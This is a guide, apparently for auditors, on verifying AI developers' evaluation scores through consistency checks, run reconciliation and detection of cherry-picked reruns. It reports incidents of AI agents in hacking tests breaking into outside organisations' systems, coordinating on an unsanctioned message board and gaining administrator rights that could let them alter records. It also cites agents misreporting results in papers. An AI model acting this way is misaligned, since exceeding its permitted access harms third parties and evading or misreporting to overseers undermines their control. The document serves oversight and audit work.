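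F1 = (2 × 81) / (2 × 81 + 150 + 19) = 0.4894

Another filter could have an F1 score of 0.5, but not one with this sensitivity and accuracy on these requests.

The mlscorecheck software automates the search. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) explains the method. For each possible number of correctly flagged cases, the program calculates how many correctly cleared cases would produce each reported score, allowing for rounding. If no pair of whole numbers fits all the scores, the scores can't have come from the test as described. Unlike a statistical test, this check can't raise a false alarm by chance. A failure shows that the scores and the description are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong.

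Their largest application was to software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each photograph is a round image in a rectangular frame, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the circle, where it is easy to tell that there are no vessels. Counting those pixels raises accuracy, and some researchers counted them while others didn't, usually without saying so. In an earlier analysis of 100 papers, about 30% of the scores fitted neither way of counting. Each of the rest fitted exactly one, so the method could identify whether the researchers had counted the outside pixels. Most of the papers had ranked algorithms by scores that were not comparable.

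Fazekas and Kovács also examined a paper on predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the womb, which reported an accuracy of 0.9447. The researchers had split the original data, 38 positive and 262 negative recordings, into five parts and tested on each in turn. None of the 918 possible splits could have produced the reported scores, but the scores were possible if the test data included artificial positive cases that the researchers had generated to balance their training data. This supports an earlier team's explanation for the nearly perfect results in 11 such papers. That team had reached its explanation more slowly, by rebuilding all 11 methods.

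The results for skin-lesion images were more mixed. Of ten highly cited papers, seven gave enough detail to test. Two of these had no inconsistencies, three had a few that might be typing errors, and two had more serious ones. One of the last two reported an accuracy higher than both sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases that the classifier gets right), which is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of those two measures. The other paper used an unusual weighting, which explained the mismatch but made its scores misleading to anyone who assumed the normal definitions.

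The method is less powerful when a paper reports few scores, rounds them heavily or averages them over several parts of the data. For such averages, the software supports only four kinds of score, and it must either be given the size of each part or try every possible split. An auditor can usually avoid these problems by asking for the counts.

### The same score in different documents

A developer may print the 31.0% in its system card (the document it publishes about a new model and its tests), in a risk report and in an internal memo. The auditor should list every place where the score appears, with the model version, number of trials and date, and ask about each difference. Under the PCAOB standard, when evidence from two sources conflicts, the auditor should do the work needed to resolve the conflict and consider its effect on the rest of the audit.

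Suppose the system card gives 31.0%, the risk report 31%, and a memo written two weeks earlier 34.1%. The first two agree after rounding, but no number of successes in 600 trials gives 34.1%, since 204 is 34.0% and 205 is 34.2%. It could be 256 successes in 750 trials, which would be five attempts at each of 150 tasks. The memo may therefore date from before the developer removed 30 tasks from the test set. If the other 600 trials are the same ones behind the 31.0% figure, the model succeeded in 70 of the 150 trials on the removed tasks, or 46.7%. The auditor should find out why the developer removed them.

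Published scores often conflict. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. Small mismatches also occur within single documents. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* puts its collection at 101,843 results, while the main text gives 101,955.

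### Right number, wrong run

A table can pass all these checks and still report results from the wrong model. If the 31.0% came from an older checkpoint, recalculating it from that run's 600 item scores would still give 31.0%.

Such mix-ups are a particular concern now that AI agents can run experiments and write up the results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 submissions from nine agents, each of which tried to write follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge had assessed each submission four times, and only 21 submissions passed its integrity checks. The judge mostly found mismatches between what a paper reported and what the agent had done, such as a claim of ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. It rarely found overt cheating, such as results written directly into the code.

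The researchers then checked 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand against the agents' files. After they set aside experimental settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source in the files. Numbers from the wrong source made up 89% of the 53 unsupported results, or an estimated 81% after adjusting for how the researchers had chosen the sample.

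In one submission, the agent reported a score from the baseline method as its new method's score. In another, a "multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for a reported value is a poor way to catch these errors, because it accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching result, and tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. Of the 85 numbers this checker approved, 78 were traceable. But it approved only about a quarter of the results, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a missing approval is a reason to look further, not evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted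 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the stricter checker.

The study covers one benchmark of scientific papers, and its labellers were members of the research team, so the 81% may not carry over to safety evaluations. Searching for a value should be a weak check there too, since any large folder of results contains many similar numbers. An auditor who finds "31.0%" in the developer's files should find out which run produced it, then check that run's checkpoint, harness version and date against the claim. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them. That would prevent many errors, though a script can also read the wrong file.

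### What to report beside a score

A developer could make most of this work easier by adding one line under the table, such as "186 of 600 trials; 120 tasks, five attempts each; 24 crashed trials counted as failures; all trials weighted equally", followed by the run's identifier.

Published results seldom include this much detail. The *Every Eval Ever* project has a standard format in which a summary score can link to a file with one record per test item, containing the prompt, the model's output and the score. The format accepts incomplete records, so its empty fields show what people leave out. Batzner and colleagues found that, across 31 reporting formats, the field for the number of samples was filled in only 30% of the time on average.

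*Evaluation Cards* builds on that collection. It traces each score through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule. For instance, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. In the 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results, the outside parties had given 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers 0.0%. These figures cover only public information, and a developer may well have the missing settings in its own logs, which an auditor can request.

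## Finding out whether runs are missing

Recalculation starts from the 600 rows the developer supplied, so it can't show whether there should have been more. Sampling those rows, or even checking all of them, has the same limit as checking the list of machines. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, tells auditors looking for omissions to select from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, an auditor can find unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents.

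### How Facebook's data lost half its US users

Researchers studying misinformation worked for about two years with Facebook data that left out roughly half of the company's US users. Facebook supplied the data through a research group, Social Science One. The data covered web links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times since the start of 2017, with counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the US figures included only people who engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

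Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered the problem when he compared the data with Facebook's "Widely Viewed Content Report", published in August 2021, and found that the two didn't match, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook announced the error on 10 September. It blamed a technical fault, apologised, and told researchers that the data for other countries were not affected, according to Engadget. An addendum to one study that had used the data, *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, describes how its researchers then tried to find out how the error had affected their results.

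Both sets of figures came from Facebook, but the August report was useful because Facebook had compiled it for a different purpose and it did not contain the mistake in the researchers' data. The half of users missing from that data were the less politically engaged, so a larger sample of the same data would have repeated the bias. Missing evaluation trials may likewise differ from the ones the auditor has.

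### Records kept for another purpose

An AI developer has several records that can serve the same purpose as the shipping documents. The most useful is usually the log of the job scheduler, the program that assigns computing work to machines.

| Record | Why the developer keeps it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler log | To share machines among staff | Each job's number, owner, start, end and exit status | Trials that ran inside a larger job |
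| Computing bills | To pay a cloud provider or charge teams | Machine hours for each account | Small runs within a large total |
| Token counts | To plan server capacity | How much text each checkpoint processed | The purpose of the work |
| Storage listings | To manage disk space | Result folders and their creation dates | Folders that someone deleted |
| Checkpoint history | To resume or repeat training | Which versions existed, and sometimes who loaded them | Copies on other systems |

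Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. When auditors use company data to estimate what a figure should be, PCAOB staff want them to consider whether the source inside the company is independent of the people responsible for that figure. By that test, a bill from the finance department is better evidence than a spreadsheet kept by the evaluation team.

Two records can also agree because one is a copy of the other. ACCA, an accountancy body, reviewed audits in which the auditor had relied on matching sales to VAT returns to show that income was complete. It advised auditors to consider what that test confirms. A company normally prepares its VAT return from its own sales records, so a sale missing from the records will also be missing from the return. Similarly, a list of runs that a script compiles from the results folder will always match the folder, even if runs are missing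 from it.

The auditor should also watch staff extract the record. ACCA suggests that an auditor who can't get a letter from the bank could watch the client log in to online banking. An AI auditor can similarly sit beside the engineer who queries the scheduler, write down the filters, and note the number of rows before anyone exports them. Many systems delete old logs automatically, so the auditor should do this early and ask the developer on the first day to preserve the logs, before any argument about access.

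### The run register

The run register on the request list should cover every run started. For each run, it should give an identifier, the start and end times, the person and account, the checkpoint, the test set and harness versions, the planned and completed numbers of trials, and the location of the results. The register is most useful if the launch program adds each entry when the run starts, before anyone knows the score. If staff fill it in afterwards, they may not bother to list runs they consider failures.

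*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) gives some evidence that a full record helps reviewers. It tested whether a classifier could detect four kinds of flaw in research by automated AI systems. The classifier did little better than chance when given only the finished paper, but its accuracy rose significantly for all four flaws when it also had the logs and code. One of the flaws was selecting results after the fact, which a reviewer can detect by comparing the reported findings with every outcome in the logs, provided the logs are complete.

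*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should by default release logs from their internal evaluations, with controls on who can read them. It lists likely objections about trade secrets, privacy, and test contamination. These objections are weaker against sharing a register, which contains identifiers and dates but no test questions or model output.

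The auditor has to check the developer's register of runs against the scheduler log, because a register can omit a run as easily as a results file can. If the developer has no register, the auditor can build one from the log.

### Reconciling in both directions

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same activity and explaining every difference. Suppose the hypothetical developer's harness submits each trial to the scheduler as a separate job. The developer's file has 600 trials, but the scheduler log has 660 jobs for the same checkpoint and test set.

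The auditor first looks in the file for each of the 660 jobs, matching on job number, task and start time. This finds the 60 jobs that have no result. The auditor then looks for the job that produced each of the 600 results. A result without a job may have come from an older run, or someone may have typed it in. The scheduler log may also be incomplete, in which case there were more than 660 jobs.

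Matching each result to its job is safer than comparing totals. If someone replaced 40 successful trials with 40 failures from an earlier checkpoint, the job records and the results would still each contain 600 trials. The auditor would find the swap only by noticing 40 jobs without results and 40 results without jobs.

METR carried out a test of this kind in August 2026. The previous month, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They coordinated through an unsanctioned message board on an internal server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on transcripts that OpenAI selected, but METR also had a copy of the messages from the server, so it could pick messages at random and look for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one.

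In the first test, 15 of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack. METR found the writers of only three in the roughly 285 transcripts it then had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that those transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

OpenAI had chosen the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. It later supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, made up of every transcript of the two main models in that evaluation, from 7 to 13 July, that contained the address of the message board. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, METR sampled another 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to an agent. With one message in the sample untraced, the true share of untraceable messages could be as high as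 4.7% at 95% confidence. This fits METR's conclusion that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

METR had a transcript from every agent, but the transcripts didn't record everything the agents did. Some ended early, and others lost a stretch of activity when an agent's workspace reset. METR estimated that the transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity. An auditor checking the 31.0% figure should compare each transcript's end time with the job's end time in the scheduler log, because a transcript that stops an hour before its job did is incomplete.

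The jump from three to six of the 15 messages shows that an item the auditor can't match may be hard to find rather than missing. The developer should therefore have a chance to look for it, as long as the auditor then checks each match.

METR had also offered to proceed with partial data if it could describe the gaps in its report. OpenAI accepted at first, because collecting everything would have taken much longer. OpenAI provided the fuller set after METR's second draft listed the missing activity as a limitation. An auditor that can't demand records can still press for them by reporting what is missing.

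### Gaps in run numbers

Many systems number jobs in order. If the developer's runs are numbered 411, 412, 414 and 415, the auditor should ask what happened to 413. Accountants make the same check on invoices and cheques.

The missing number may have an innocent explanation, such as another team sharing the counter or a job failing before it started. The auditor can find out by requesting every job in the range, whoever owned it. Unbroken numbers don't prove that the records are complete, because leaving out the last run creates no gap. The auditor should therefore get the latest number from the scheduler itself. The check doesn't work if the system gives jobs random identifiers, or if staff can renumber the results before handing them over.

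### Cut-off dates

A list of runs can be complete for the dates it covers and still leave out a run from the day before. Financial auditors check for this kind of problem with cut-off testing, which the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2014) describes as testing sales for a sufficient period before and after year-end to see whether the company recorded them in the right period.

Suppose a developer says it tested its model from 3 to 14 March. The auditor should ask for scheduler records from the day the developer created the checkpoint until the day it published the score. Staff might call a run on 1 March a pilot or a run on 20 March a follow-up, but both could belong in the count. The auditor also has to check the log's time zone, because a job that started in California on the evening of 2 March is dated 3 March in Coordinated Universal Time.

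Whoever sets the dates an investigation covers can limit what the auditor finds. OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It also reported that agents compromised OpenAI's infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, but this was outside METR's remit, and METR did not have the transcripts.

### Runs under other names

The auditor should search for things any run would need, such as the checkpoint file, the folder of test questions, or the names of the 120 tasks. A search for the project name "cyber-eval" will not find a run that an engineer launched as "test2" from a personal account. OpenAI used the same approach when it searched for the message board's address. The auditor should also ask which contractors and outside evaluators had access to the checkpoint, since their runs may appear only in their own accounts.

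Token totals can show whether such a search has missed much. Suppose the 660 trials used an average of two million tokens each, or 1.32 billion in total. If the server counted 1.92 billion for this checkpoint over the same period, 600 million tokens are unaccounted for, enough for another 300 trials. Staff may have been using the model for other work, but the auditor now has a reason to ask. The comparison has to be for a specific checkpoint and period, because 300 trials would probably be too small to notice in a bill for the whole company.

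### Anthropic's missing transcripts

Even a company searching its own records can start from an incomplete set of runs. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its cyber evaluations to see whether its models had also reached the real internet from tests meant to be sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) announced on 30 July that the company had reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have gained internet access, and had found three incidents in which a model broke into another organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

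In August, staff who were assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the review had missed. The models in these runs also had internet access, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first scan relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many of them and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

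Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many from evaluations unrelated to hacking, and logs from training. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

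The first population depended on Anthropic's belief about which tests could reach the internet. Mistaken beliefs about this had also caused the incidents, since neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that a faulty configuration had left the connection open. The wider search depended much less on what staff believed, because it looked for traces of internet access in the transcripts. An auditor who asks for "all runs of the cyber evaluation" has the same problem as the first population did, because staff will supply the runs they think belong to it.

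The figure of 141,006 counted only what the first search had covered, though its precision may have made the search look exhaustive. The dates could also have been misleading. An auditor who took April as the start of the problem would have requested records from April onwards and missed the January incident. Anthropic's later agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents.

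The wider search found all four known incidents again. This was a sensible check but a small one, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search, and unknown ones might look different.

### Explaining the 60 trials

In the invented example, the auditor has 60 jobs with no results. The worst case for the developer's claim is that the model succeeded in all 60, which would raise its score to 246 out of 660, or 37.3%. This is still below the 40% threshold, so the missing results alone can't overturn the claim.

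If the 60 missing trials stay unexplained, they use up most of the room for other errors. At 660 trials, the threshold is 264 successes, 18 more than the worst case. Reaching it would therefore take 18 misgraded trials, or 4.3% of the 414 recorded failures, instead of the original 54. By the earlier formula, the auditor now needs a clean sample of 68 failures instead of 22 to rule out enough misgrading to reach the threshold.

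AS 2315 covers a similar situation, in which an auditor can't examine a sampled item because the documents are missing. If treating the item as wrong wouldn't change the conclusion, the auditor doesn't have to examine it. But the auditor should still evaluate why the documents are missing, and whether the reason affects the assessment of fraud risk or the integrity of management. The developer's full claim included a statement that no other trials belong in the count, which is now in doubt. Whatever removed 60 trials from this file may also have removed trials from others.

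The pattern of the missing trials often suggests where to look:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Five trials each of 12 tasks | Someone removed the tasks from the test set | The change history and the reasons for removal |
| One extra trial of 60 tasks | The harness repeated trials that crashed | Whether the original attempts really crashed |
| All from one evening | Someone stopped a second run | Who stopped it, and whether they had seen any scores |
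| All from one machine | A disk or network fault lost the results | Fault reports from that date |

Suppose the developer says all 60 trials crashed at launch. In the scheduler log, 41 ended within a minute with an error, which supports the explanation. The other 19 ran for about as long as a normal trial, so the model probably did attempt those tasks. The auditor should ask for their transcripts, or for backups if someone has deleted them. If the developer can produce neither, the worst case is now 205 successes out of 619, or 33.1%. The partial explanation has reduced the possible effect on the score, but the developer's first answer was wrong for 19 trials.

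### What reconciliation cannot catch

Comparing the results file with scheduler logs won't reveal a missing run if it took place on hardware the logs don't cover. An engineer could copy the checkpoint to a separate cluster, or a contractor could test it on rented machines and email the scores. If the auditor has only the main cluster's scheduler log, it can match the results file even though both omit these runs.

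Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide a similar problem into parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One part is checking that a country's declared uses of computing power comply with the rules. Another is checking that there are no undeclared uses, which requires an account of everything that known data centres did and evidence that there are no hidden ones. They suggest measuring a data centre's power use to estimate its total computing, then checking whether the declared work adds up to that total. But their proposals are for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, and a 600-trial evaluation could easily use less computing than the estimate's margin of error.

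Evaluations that run inside other jobs are also hard to find. If a developer tests its model automatically during training, the scheduler may record only one long training job. The auditor then needs the training program's own logs, which the same team may control.

Someone could also delete a run from both records, and the auditor would see no difference between them. In the OpenAI case, the agents under test were among those who might have altered the record. They had obtained administrator rights on the system that ran the message server by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the messages the next day. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the record but could not rule it out. Tamper-evident logs make such changes easier to detect.

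Another limitation of METR's tracing test was that it could find only agents that had written to that message board. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that these services carried a small minority of the communication, but an agent that used only other channels would not have appeared in the sample.

If no available record covers a run, the auditor has to rely on people to reveal it. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which could in principle reveal any kind of violation and need little new technology. It is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. An auditor can at least ask each engineer separately where else anyone ran the model, then request the records from every place they name.

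## Finding out whether results were picked from repeated runs

Reconciliation may show that a developer made more runs than it published. If it published only the run with the lowest score, that score is misleading, even though its trials really happened and were added up correctly, because the developer picked a run that scored low by chance.

### Four ways of picking a result

The effect is easiest to calculate if we simplify the example. Suppose the model attempts each of the 120 tasks once instead of five times, and its true chance of success on every task is 40%, exactly at the danger threshold. A developer that ran the tests once and honestly reported the score would report 40% on average. The table shows the average reported score under four other practices.

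| Practice | What the developer does | Average reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking a run | Makes five passes and reports the lowest | 34.8% |
| Selective rerunning | Repeats every successful trial once and keeps the second result | 16% |
| Stopping when the number looks right | Adds passes until the pooled score is below 40%, up to five | About 38% |
| Choosing a set-up | Tries five prompts once each and reports the lowest score | 32.6% |

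The last row assumes that some prompts really work better than others, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points around a mean of 40%. Trying five checkpoints would have the same effect if the checkpoints differed as much.

Selective rerunning distorts scores the most, though it can look like careful checking. Staff who see a surprising success may suspect a loophole and run the task again. This model would fail the repeat 60% of the time, so if staff repeated all 48 expected successes, only about 19 would remain. Repeating just ten of them would still lower the score to 35%. A developer that wanted a high score could instead repeat the failures and report 64%.

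Stopping early moves the average much less, but it is an effective way to get under a threshold. Ignoring exact ties, a single pass has a 50% chance of scoring below 40%. If the developer can add up to four more passes and stops as soon as the pooled score falls below 40%, the chance rises to 75%. If it runs five passes and reports the lowest, the chance is 97%.

### How large the bias is

A trial with success probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 when *p* is 0.4. The score is the average of 120 such trials, so its variance is 0.24 / 120 = 0.002. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.045, so the score from a typical pass differs from the true rate by about 4.5 percentage points.

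With two passes, the scores differ by 1.13 standard errors on average, and the lower one is half that distance, 0.56 standard errors, below the true rate. For *k* independent passes with roughly normal scores, the average of the lowest is

μ − *e*<sub>*k*</sub>σ, where *e*<sub>*k*</sub> = ∫ *x* · *k* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> d*x*

Here μ is the true rate, σ is the standard error, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The average of the highest pass is μ + *e*<sub>*k*</sub>σ.

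| Passes | *e*<sub>*k*</sub> | Average of the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 34.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 33.1% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 29.9% |

Most of the bias from picking comes from the first few passes, so a developer can gain from it without running many. If a model's true rate is 45% and the threshold is 40%, a single pass would fall below the threshold only about 12% of the time, but the lowest of five passes would do so about 46% of the time.

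### When rerunning changes nothing

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes reruns less noisy. If task *i* has success probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the variance of one pass over *N* tasks is

(1/*N*²) × Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

A task that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to this sum. If the model always solves 48 tasks and never solves the other 72, every pass scores exactly 40%, so picking the lowest pass makes no difference. If it always solves 36, never solves 60, and solves each of the other 24 half the time, the sum is 6 and the standard error is 2.0 points. The lowest of five passes then averages 37.6%. The earlier figure of 4.5 points is the largest standard error that reruns can produce when the average success rate is 40%.

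*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates "data variance", which comes from the choice of test questions, from "prediction variance", which comes from randomness in the model's answers. Rerunning the same questions changes only the answers, so an error bar that covers both sources of variance is too wide for judging how much a developer could gain from reruns.

With five attempts per task, the auditor can estimate the sum from the item scores. If the 186 successes in the original example came from 38 tasks, 37 of which were solved on every attempt, the standard error would be less than 0.2 points, and picking among reruns would gain the developer almost nothing. If every task had the same 31% chance of success, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the lowest of five full runs would average 2.2 points below the true rate.

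The auditor can also calculate how many hidden runs it would take to explain a low score. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 40% on every task reports 37 successes from one pass over 120 tasks, or 30.8%. A developer would need nearly 30 passes to have an even chance of getting at least one score that low, and could easily run that many. For the original 31.0% from 600 trials, the developer would need more than 100,000 runs. Picking the lowest score from repeated runs therefore can't plausibly explain that figure, provided that the developer changed nothing between runs.

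### Choosing among prompts and checkpoints

When a developer tries different prompts or checkpoints, the scores vary because of real differences between the set-ups as well as luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of the set-ups' true success rates. The lowest of *k* scores is then, on average, *e*<sub>*k*</sub>√(σ² + τ²) below the mean. A fraction σ² / (σ² + τ²) of this gap comes from luck, and that part disappears if someone runs the chosen set-up again.

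In the table of four practices, both standard deviations are 4.5 points, so half of the 7.4-point gap is luck. The chosen prompt scored 32.6% but would average 36.3% on a fresh run. The other 3.7 points are a real difference, because this prompt gets less out of the model. That difference isn't reassuring in a test for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can use a better prompt.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the part of a selected result that is due to luck the "winner's curse". To correct for it, they end the search and freeze a shortlist of prompts or other configurations. They then repeatedly split tasks that weren't used in the search into two groups, using one to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models, this could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat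 the default. An auditor should ask for at least a fresh run of the chosen set-up, preferably on tasks the developer didn't use to choose it.

Similar variants also give a developer fewer chances of a lucky high score than their number suggests, because they tend to get the same questions right. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 related variants increase the lead needed to be convincing as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would, depending on how correlated their scores are. Since outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried, Yang and Chen's method calculates the largest number for which a published lead would still be convincing.

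The answer depends on the correlation between variants, which is hard to estimate. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, it was 0.90 across all the questions pooled together but 0.46 for the combined score used for ranking. The correlation for the combined score rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects instead of single questions. An auditor with the developer's files can measure the correlation between the actual variants, which is a good reason to ask for every variant's item scores and not only a count of the variants.

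Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on the Open LLM Leaderboard in which a model ranked directly above one from another provider. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had picked which results to report, so selection was often not the main problem in their data.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about picking results concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that companies could test several private variants on the site, see their ratings, and release only the best.

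The researchers collected sample votes from January to March 2025 and leaderboard records from January 2024 to April 2025. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for image tasks. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Cohere Labs, which did some of the work, is part of a company that competes on the same leaderboard. According to The Logic, Cohere Labs corrected the paper's figures for Google's private tests after publication.

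Singh and colleagues estimated the gain in two ways. One was a simulation. The preprint puts the simulated gain at about 100 rating points from ten variants in one passage, and at about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right, because the expected maximum rating rises with the number of variants.

The other was an experiment on the site itself. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

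Arena replied that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that every provider could use it. It also objected that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, picking among 50 variants after 3,000 votes gained about 11 points, and the advantage faded as new votes came in. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers confused luck with real differences between models, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

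The identical copies' ratings had error margins of roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the formula for the highest of several scores gives an expected gain of about 24 points for the best of 50 identical copies. Arena's estimate of an 11-point gain implies a standard error of about 5 points, as one would expect with more votes. Both gains are far below 100 points, so Arena has a good case against the larger simulated gain. But the two copies' ratings show that a company could climb several places by luck, which supports the paper's main complaint.

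In its first public reply, which was weaker, Arena said that it published only the score of the model a company released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed and thought this skipped over a point in the paper. The rule does not prevent picking if the company chooses which model to release after seeing the ratings.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, extends this to any privately tested model. The score is now marked as preliminary until there are "enough fresh votes", but Arena no longer specifies how many.

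A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule but drops a sentence that let companies choose the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) when Arena tested a public model. Nobody can stop a test of a public model once it begins. Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw them. The paper had recommended capping the number of variants and banning the withdrawal of low scorers, but Arena has adopted neither recommendation. The fresh votes do address the part of the gain that came from luck, as a fresh run of a chosen prompt does.

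### Retest rules from drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have faced this problem for decades. A laboratory tests a sample from each batch, and sometimes the result falls outside the permitted range. The batch may be bad, or the analyst may have spilled some of the solution. Repeating the test until it gives a passing result, then ignoring the failures without scientific justification, is called "testing into compliance".

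The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sued Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, partly over this practice. The US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided the case, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, in 1993, and the judge took a position between the two sides. The government argued that a batch fails if it has even one failing result that nobody can invalidate. The judge called this extreme and left room for scientific judgment, but required a company to investigate a failing result before retesting and to decide in advance when testing would end.

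The judge also rejected one of Barr's standard procedures. When an investigation of a failed chemical test was inconclusive, two more analysts retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests and the average of all three results passed. Suppose a batch has an even chance of passing each test. After one failure, it would pass two retests 25% of the time, but seven in a row less than 1% of the time. The judge did not set a fixed number of retests, but noted that five passes out of six were not enough to overcome an unexplained failure, while seven out of eight might be.

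An article in the trade journal BioPharm International argued that the judge's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's later actions had turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one, but it also called repeating a test until it passes the most significant abuse of statistics in the field.

The current guidance, FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is not legally binding, but it is detailed enough to adapt to AI evaluations:

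| Rule for a drug laboratory | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Invalidate a result only for a documented event that could have caused it | Discard a trial only if the log contains a fault that could have changed its outcome |
| Set the maximum number of retests in advance | Set the maximum number of reruns before the first trial |
| Don't finish a test with an obvious error just to see the result | Stop a faulty run before anyone sees its score |
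| Report all results, passing and failing | Report every run, including those the developer set aside |
| Average repeated measurements only if the written method calls for it | Pool runs only in the way the plan describes |

The last rule exists because an average can hide a problem. The FDA gives the example of a drug that must contain 90% to 110% of the stated amount. If the first test gives 89% and two retests give 90% and 91%, the average of 90% passes, but the retests tend to confirm the original failure. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% have the same average but suggest that the test is unreliable.

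The FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer to release a batch after an unexplained failure. In its example, the first result is 89.5%, seven retests are all close to 99%, and a full investigation of the laboratory and the production process finds nothing wrong. The original result still stays in the record.

AI trials are much noisier than chemical tests, so one surprising success is weaker evidence than one failed tablet assay. The Barr judge similarly accepted more retesting and averaging for microbiological tests than for chemical tests, because living organisms vary. An evaluation developer can reasonably plan five attempts per task and average them, but shouldn't add a sixth only for the tasks where the fifth succeeded.

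### Checking the developer's reruns

The auditor should list every rerun, with the reason, the person who decided on it, and the time of the decision. The time matters most when the auditor compares it with the moment when anyone first saw a score. Suppose the records of the single-pass example contain four passes:

| Pass | Score | Recorded reason for setting it aside | Time of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
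| 1 | 50 / 120 (41.7%) | Tool server set up wrongly | Two days after the score |
| 2 | None; stopped after 31 tasks | Disk full | Automatic, before scoring |
| 3 | 47 / 120 (39.2%) | Settings "looked off" | One hour after the score |
| 4 | 41 / 120 (34.2%) | Published | |

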